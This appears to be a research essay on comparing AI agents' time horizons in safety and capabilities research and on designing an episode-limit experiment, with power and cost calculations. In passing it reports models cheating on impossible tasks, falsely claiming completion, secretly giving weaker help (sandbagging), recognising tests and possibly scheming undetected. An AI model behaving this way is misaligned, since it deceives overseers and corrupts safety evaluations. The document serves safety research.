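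A safeguard can also bias the comparison the other way. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 applied to capabilities research, and according to the page that Willison links to, users would never know if Claude stopped helping them. Researchers can count refusals, but they might mistake deliberately weaker help for a lack of ability and report too short a horizon for capabilities research.

Developers could solve much of this by giving evaluators versions of their models without the filters and limits. If they don't, a study can report two horizons, one that counts refusals as failures and one that leaves out the refused tasks. A safety team that has to use the public model needs the first figure. The second is closer to the model's ability, although it could be misleading if the refused tasks were harder or easier than the rest.

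### Errors that nobody notices

In the tasks discussed so far, graders knew whether an agent had succeeded. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment research they often won't. They consider what could go wrong even if the agents are honest and don't sabotage the work. They focus on the final product of the research, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming. If that estimate is wrong and nobody can tell, a developer could deploy a dangerous model.

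Bowkis and colleagues divide tasks into crisp ones, where experts can check the answer, and fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when people's judgment on them is systematically wrong. They point out that physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. People can still train a model on some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a bus in a picture, because they can recognise one themselves even if they can't define what a bus looks like.

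An individual study may be wrong, for example because it concludes too much from an honesty test that the model recognised as a test. People may also combine sound studies badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Anyone who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

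Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the chance of scheming is 20% before anyone reads the papers. If the model isn't scheming, every study gives a reassuring result. If it is, each study still has a 50% chance of giving one. Ten reassuring results from independent studies would reduce the chance of scheming to 0.02%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten studies would be reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The same ten results would then reduce the chance of scheming only to about 2.5%, which is a hundred times higher.

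Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI research could make them harder to catch:

- Training rewards work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't. For instance, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.
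- Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so their errors tend to coincide.
- Agents can produce far more research than people can review carefully.
- Some future arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow.

Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible programming tasks as evidence that current models present bad work as good. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely said in 29% of cases that it had finished. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They argue that other errors are harder to catch, but they don't measure how often reviewers miss mistakes in real alignment research.

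In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't rely on this, because the experiment that exposes an over-optimistic estimate may be the deployment of a dangerous model. Trusting AI-written research less would reduce the danger of false confidence, but it would also waste much of the agents' work, because readers would have to discount the good studies along with the bad.

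Errors that graders miss make the measured time horizon too long. If graders wrongly passed 40% of an agent's failed attempts at every task length, the measured horizon would be 6.4 times as long as the true one at METR's average slope, the same factor by which a 40% refusal rate would shorten it. Weaker checking of safety work could therefore partly explain a safety horizon that looks as long as the capabilities horizon. Planting known errors in some of the work and counting how many the graders find would give a rough correction, though planted errors may be easier to spot than those nobody would think to plant.

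### Turning alignment work into scored tasks

One response to this argument is to replace hard-to-check tasks, where possible, with measurable versions of the same problem. The studies of weak-to-strong supervision and of ten alignment failures both did this. Wen and colleagues accept that most current alignment research doesn't come with a score. But they argue that agents can already take over the part that does, which would free people to work on vaguer and riskier questions. They also hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would make it possible to train models on problems that nobody can grade.

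Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to score difficult judgments. An agent could continue a research project from its early notes, and graders could compare the result with what the original team later found, as long as the project finished after the agent's training cutoff. Non-experts could supervise an agent on questions that experts can answer, which would show how often errors get past people who know less than the agent. Researchers could test how well agents combine evidence by asking them to predict sets of related events whose outcomes will become known.

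These proposals weaken the claim that alignment research is impossible to measure. The argument does not rule out scored tests of judgment, and a study that included them would cover much more of safety research than one in which agents only had to reduce a fault.

A scored version of a research problem first leaves out the decision about what to score. People chose weak-to-strong supervision as the problem and predictions about chatbot replies as the test, so the agents did not have to judge whether either was a good choice. Wen and colleagues expect the main obstacle in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing good measures. If they are right, a time horizon based on their task would leave out the work that was becoming most important.

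The link between the score and safety may also be weak. Anthropic notes that some alignment failures are too rare or too recent to have a benchmark. An agent could greatly reduce all ten failures in the study without fixing the most dangerous fault. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Testing a method on new data catches only some of these problems. Wen and colleagues found that, on the mathematics and programming versions of their task, methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on the harder questions held back as a check, which contained the same patterns. They recommend testing methods on entirely different datasets. This is stricter, but someone still has to judge which datasets are different enough.

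Capabilities researchers also work with imperfect scores, but they find out sooner when a score is misleading. If a model does well on a programming benchmark but badly for customers, the customers complain and the developer changes the benchmark. If a deception score stops tracking deception, the developer may get no complaints, because people don't notice when a model deceives them well.

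## How a separate measurement could be run

Comparing time horizons in safety and capabilities research would require building a set of tasks from both fields, timing qualified people on them and grading the results by the same standard. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues consider evaluations on research tasks one of the most straightforward ways for AI companies to compare progress in the two fields, but add that evaluations of safety work such as interpretability and red-teaming still need to be developed. A more direct experiment would test how an episode limit affects agents' work, without measuring time horizons.

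### Sampling tasks from real projects

The study team could ask AI companies, universities and safety organisations for records of recent projects, such as calendars, code changes and experiment logs. It would then pick working hours at random and ask the researcher which task each hour belonged to. A 16-hour task is sixteen times as likely to be picked this way as a one-hour task, so the sample shows what share of working hours goes to tasks of each length, which the loss formula requires. Picking from a list of finished tasks would instead produce mostly short tasks. The team should also keep tasks that the researcher failed or abandoned, since otherwise the sample would contain only problems that somebody could solve.

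Epoch AI has already tested models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The two models in the title roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on the real tasks. Tasks from real projects can evidently reveal differences between models with similar benchmark scores.

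For each task, the team has to recreate the starting point, with only the code, data and notes that existed then. Agents must not have seen the answer, so the projects should be unpublished and more recent than the models' training data, like the papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The team won't be able to recreate tasks that depended on a long talk with a colleague or a training run costing millions of dollars. It should report what share of each field's hours it had to leave out.

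### Labelling the tasks

Before any agent attempts the tasks, three raters would label each one from a description that doesn't name the team or company. They would judge whether the work was mainly for safety, mainly for capabilities, or equally for both. They would also record how soon a researcher finds out whether a step has worked (minutes, hours, or days and longer). Finally, they would record how the result could be judged (by a program, by experts who would agree, or by experts who might not).

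The team can use the last two labels to separate a task's purpose from features that often go with it. If the sample has few hard-to-grade capabilities tasks, such as choosing which research direction to pursue next, the team should draw more of them. It should do the same for safety tasks that a program can grade. It can then weight the results by each kind of task's share of the field's real work.

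### Timing and grading

People and agents should work under the same conditions. According to METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, both groups in RE-Bench got a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 GPUs and a way to score their progress. The experts who are timed should know the field but not the project, and the team should assign them to tasks at random within their speciality. ErnestScribbler warns that if stronger people attempted METR's harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are.

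Safety and capabilities tasks need different experts, and one group may be faster. ErnestScribbler found a 2.3-fold shift from such differences. A shift that large in only one field could create or hide a twofold gap between the two. One remedy is to have both groups complete the same ordinary software tasks. If the safety experts take 20% longer on those, the team can adjust their times on the research tasks.

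These shared tasks could also help when experts are out of practice at working without AI. *Cyborg evals*, a post on LessWrong, gives a hypothetical example of a task that took engineers eight hours in 2024 and takes them 20 hours unaided today. Using the new time would make an agent's horizon look 2.5 times as long. If the shared tasks have human times from 2024, the team can measure how much slower people have become and correct for it.

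Letting the experts use AI would hide the difference the study is looking for if AI helps more with capabilities research than with safety research. The experts' times would shrink more on capabilities tasks, making those tasks and the agent's horizon on them look shorter. Asking experts to guess the times is no better, because people and AI are both bad at estimating how long work takes, as *We need to get serious about uplift studies* points out.

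Two experts would then grade each result without knowing whether a person or an agent produced it. They should grade both fields this way, even where a program could score the results, so that both are held to the same standard. Graders may recognise an AI's writing style, so everyone should submit results in a fixed template, and graders should guess whether a person or an agent wrote each one. If they usually guess right, the grading wasn't blind. The pass mark would be the typical result of an expert who had the full time.

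### One model for both fields

The team could fit a single formula to all of an agent's results:

log-odds of success = α − β · log₂(t) − δ · S − φ · F − γ · G

Here α is the agent's ability, β is the slope and t is the human time. S is 1 for a safety task and 0 for a capabilities task. F and G are the ratings for slow feedback and difficulty of grading. The coefficient δ shows how much harder safety tasks are than capabilities tasks of the same length, with equally fast feedback and equally easy grading. It converts into a ratio of horizons:

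safety horizon / capabilities horizon = 2^(−δ/β)

If δ and β are both 0.6, the safety horizon is half as long as the capabilities horizon. An agent that completes a capabilities research task half the time would complete a safety research task of the same length 35% of the time.

The team should also fit the formula without F and G. That version measures the whole gap between the fields, including any part caused by slower feedback in safety work. This is the gap to use for predicting the effects of an episode limit, which would apply to the fields as they are. The version with F and G helps explain the gap. If including them brings δ to about zero, agents are no worse at safety research as such, and they would struggle just as much with capabilities work that is equally hard to check.

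The item-response model of Nguyen and Fithian would be a good starting point, because it already allows for tasks in the same family to be unusually easy or hard together. The families would be the projects the tasks came from. The team could replace log₂(t) with their spline if difficulty is flat over some range of lengths. The team should also check whether the slope differs between the fields, since the 80% horizons depend on it.

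### How many tasks the study needs

A pass or fail is most informative when the outcome is hardest to predict. Statisticians measure this with p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. It is highest at 50% and close to zero when success or failure is nearly certain. Suppose the agent has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6, and the tasks have seven lengths, up to three doublings either side of the horizon:

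| Human time | Chance of success | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% | 0.122 |
| 1 hour | 77% | 0.178 |
| 2 hours | 65% | 0.229 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0.250 |
| 8 hours | 35% | 0.229 |
| 16 hours | 23% | 0.178 |
| 32 hours | 14% | 0.122 |

With equal numbers of tasks at each length, the average of the last column, v, is 0.187. If the agent attempts n tasks once each, the variance of its estimated horizon, measured in doublings, is 1/(n · β² · v). The variance of the difference between two fields is twice that. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to be 2.8 standard errors. For a difference of d doublings, each field therefore needs

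n = 2 · 2.8² / (β² · v · d²)

A twofold difference is one doubling, so detecting it takes about 230 tasks per field (15.7 / (0.36 × 0.187)), with about 33 at each length.

This assumes that the slope is the same in both fields, that the tasks are independent and that both horizons are near the middle of the range. The team can't take the middle from a published benchmark, given the 33-fold gap that Naam found between benchmark horizons and those inside OpenAI. A pilot with about 30 tasks per field would give a rough idea of where to centre the lengths. Changing one assumption at a time gives these numbers:

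| Change | Tasks per field |
|---|---|
| None | 230 |
| The true difference is fourfold | 60 |
| The true difference is 1.5-fold | 680 |
| The slope is 0.46, as in OpenAI's figures | 360 |
| The slope is 0.3 | 760 |
| Three tasks come from each project, with a correlation of 0.2 between their results | 330 |
| 60% of safety tasks and 20% of capabilities tasks are hard to grade | 280 |
| Errors in human times widen the intervals by 14% | 300 |

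The 14% comes from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data. The row about grading applies when the formula includes G and the team hasn't balanced the sample. The more strongly a task's purpose is correlated with how hard it is to grade, the harder it is to tell their effects apart. If 90% of safety tasks and 10% of capabilities tasks were hard to grade, the study would need 650 tasks per field.

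Showing that two horizons are similar takes more tasks than showing that they differ twofold. With 230 tasks per field, the 95% confidence interval for their ratio would extend by a factor of about 1.6 above and below the estimate. If the horizons were identical, the whole interval would have a 60% chance of falling between one half and two. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 310 tasks per field.

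Existing suites are mostly too small. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which compares seven models on long AI research tasks, has 36 tasks, in which agents optimise models, algorithms or computing systems. If each suite below had an equally large counterpart in the other field, with lengths spread as above, these are the smallest differences it could reliably detect:

| Suite | Tasks | Smallest detectable difference |
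|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 | More than 20-fold |
| *Beyond Final Scores* | 36 | About 6-fold |
| MLE-bench | 75 | 3.4-fold |
| MLS-Bench | 140 | 2.4-fold |
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | 228 | 2-fold |

METR's suite has 228 tasks, which is about the right number for one field, but they come from only 79 families and most are general software work.

Running the agent several times on each task helps less than adding tasks. GPT-5, for instance, had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If its chance on those was 50%, the correlation ρ between two runs at the same task was about two-thirds. With r runs per task, the number of tasks needed changes by a factor of

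(1 + (r − 1) · ρ) / r

Running each task six times would reduce the number of tasks needed from 230 to about 170, and no number of runs would reduce it below 155. Nguyen and Fithian's model accounts for this by giving less weight to tasks with many runs. Repeated runs still show whether an agent fails a task every time or only sometimes, which matters when deciding whether to try again.

### What the experts' time would cost

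*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another LessWrong post, estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and cost more than $1 million. That is at least $310 an hour, about twice the $150 that Chen and colleagues paid alignment researchers. Paying much less may not work. METR cut its rate from $150 to $50 an hour in a study of software developers, and Becker, Rush and colleagues think this affected who took part (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026).

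About half of the attempts at METR's longer tasks succeeded, so getting one successful time per task takes roughly two attempts. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, timing both fields would cost:

| Longest task | Tasks per field | Expert hours | Cost at $150 an hour | Cost at $310 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 230 | 8,400 | $1.3 million | $2.6 million |
| 16 hours | 230 | 4,800 | $720,000 | $1.5 million |

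Leaving out the 32-hour tasks saves over 40% of the cost, and the study can still detect a twofold difference with the same number of tasks. The agent fails most 32-hour tasks, so they provide little information about its horizon. But without them, the team would have to assume that the curve keeps its shape beyond 16 hours. As a compromise, the team could time mostly shorter tasks and include a few long ones as a check.

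METR usually has about four people attempt each task, and doing the same here would double these figures. Grading would add about 2,800 hours, or $410,000 at $150 an hour, if each task had two human results and one agent result and two graders each spent an hour on every result.

At these prices, running the agent more times on each task saves money because fewer tasks need timing. In the version with 32-hour tasks, each task costs about $2,700 to time. Six runs on each of 170 tasks would be cheaper than one run on each of 230 if a run cost less than about $230, even before counting the savings on grading people's work.

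Horizons would grow about tenfold in a year at the doubling time Kinniment and colleagues estimate, so the agents tested could be out of date by the time the team published. The human completion times would still be usable. If the team keeps the tasks secret, it can test new models on them, paying only for computing and grading, until the models pass nearly all the tasks.

### Testing an episode limit directly

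The more direct experiment would be to give an agent the same tasks with and without an episode limit and compare how much the limit lowers performance in each field. Unlike a time horizon, the result would reflect how well agents can split the work.

Without a limit, the agent would work on the task in one continuous run. With a limit, a new episode would start whenever the previous one reached it, and the next agent would get the code, the data and a written note from the previous agent. Both versions would have the same total computing budget, including the computing used to write and read notes. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from a shortage of computing or a loss of continuity.

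The two-hour limit is in human time, so the team can't enforce it directly. It could measure how much compute the agent typically uses on the two-hour tasks it completes, and end each episode at that amount. The notes also need a maximum length, because an agent that could pass on its entire record would hardly be limited. For the same reason, no agent should stay on as a coordinator while others are replaced. A third version that passes on only code and data, without notes, would show how much of the loss the notes prevent.

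The team would have to put as much effort into setting up agents for short episodes as for long runs. Developers have built many of their tools for long runs, and an agent used to long runs may write poor notes. On automatically scored tasks, the agents should also be allowed to use their episodes for independent attempts and submit the best one, since a real developer would do that.

Only tasks longer than the limit need to be run both with and without it. Suppose the agent completes 40% of these tasks in each field without the limit, and 30% in one field and 15% in the other with it. The limit then reduces the completion rate by 25% in the first field and 63% in the second. Suppose also that the agent completes 5% of the tasks only under the limit, because of chance or a fresh start. Detecting the difference between the two reductions with 80% power would then take about 170 long tasks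 per field, each run once with the limit and once without.

The experiment needs no new timed attempts by people. Rough times from the project records are enough to show which tasks exceed the limit, and graders can compare the agent's result with the original researchers' result. Two graders spending an hour on each result would take about 1,360 hours in total, or about $200,000 at $150 an hour. That is much cheaper than measuring two horizons, and it comes closer to what a developer considering a limit wants to know. I would prioritize it if money were short.

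The experiment's result applies only to the limits and agents tested. A team that tested a two-hour limit couldn't calculate the effect of an eight-hour limit without more runs. With horizons, slopes and the task-length mix, the team could make at least a rough prediction.

### What company records could add

AI companies have far more data than any study could collect. OpenAI already sorts its agents' tasks by outcome and length, and its researchers' effort by area. A company could tabulate success by both research area and task length. About 390 tasks per area at one length would give 80% power to detect a ten-percentage-point difference in success rates. The table should also show how many tasks the company excluded and how often people intervened.

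Some work recorded as successful will turn out to be flawed. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies review AI-generated work and record what share has defects at each level of human supervision. Doing this separately for safety and capabilities work would show whether one field's success rate is more inflated than the other's. They also suggest asking staff on different teams, such as safety and pre-training, how much AI speeds them up. This takes little effort, but it measures what people believe about their productivity.

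A company that adopted an episode limit could learn even more by introducing it in stages, choosing at random which teams start first and comparing their progress with that of teams still working without a limit. This would capture effects that a set of separate tasks would miss, such as one blocked analysis delaying several experiments.

Publishing the results could be harder than collecting them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. A company might be more willing to publish only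 the ratio of its success rates in safety and capabilities research. Chan and colleagues propose that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with published totals for the whole industry.

A company that uses its records to compare safety and capabilities research should choose how to analyse them before it sees the results, because the choice of method can change the estimate. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

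### METR's fixed-task pilot

Most researchers now work with AI, so a study of agents working alone covers only part of how AI affects research. The traditional way to measure how much AI helps people is to have them do some tasks with it and others without it. METR tried this with software developers, but Becker and colleagues found that many no longer wanted to take part if they had to work without AI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some also held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

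METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids these problems by giving every participant AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

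The pilot compares how fast people work with two different models, and the same method could compare fields. If people were 1.8 times as fast with a newer model than with an older one on capabilities tasks, but 1.2 times as fast on safety tasks, AI progress would be helping capabilities research more, whatever the agents' time horizons were. Each field would need many tasks, since a difference between one safety task and one capabilities task might come from those particular tasks. The pilot doesn't show how fast people would be without AI. It also can't provide a time horizon, because a person can divide up the work and correct the AI's mistakes.

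The method could also test an episode limit, which restarts an agent after a set amount of work. Some participants would get an agent with the limit, and others would get the same agent without it. If the limit worsened the performance of agents working alone but barely slowed the participants whose agent had it, people could evidently make up for most of the lost continuity, perhaps more easily in one field than in the other.

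### Deciding in advance what the results would mean

Before running any agents, the team should publish its labels, its formula and the results that would count for each answer. For the episode-limit experiment, the main result would be the share of work that an agent still completes under the limit, relative to what it completes without one. Dividing this share for safety research by the share for capabilities research gives a ratio that is below 1 if safety research loses more:

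| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | Answer it supports |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 1 | The limit costs safety research more |
| Entirely above 1 | The limit costs capabilities research more |
| Entirely between 0.8 and 1.25 | Any difference is small |
| Anything else | The study can't tell |

An interval from 0.85 to 0.95 would support both the first and third answers, meaning that safety research loses more, but not by much. The range from 0.8 to 1.25 is a judgment about how large a difference developers could ignore, so the team should ask them before setting it.

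The horizons would help explain the answer. If safety research lost more and had a shorter horizon, but the gap in horizons disappeared once the formula included feedback and grading, the best response might be to exempt some hard-to-check work in both fields from the limit. If the gap remained, the team would look for causes specific to safety tasks, such as refusals, sandbagging or a lack of training on similar work. If the horizons were the same but the losses differed, the likely causes would be the mix of task lengths and how easily agents can split the work.

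A shorter time horizon in safety research would not by itself be evidence that an episode limit hinders safety research more than capabilities research. If both fields had the same slope and task-length mix, and tasks were not split, it would predict that the limit hinders safety research less. The team should write this down before it starts, because many readers will take a shorter safety horizon as an argument against episode limits once it is reported.
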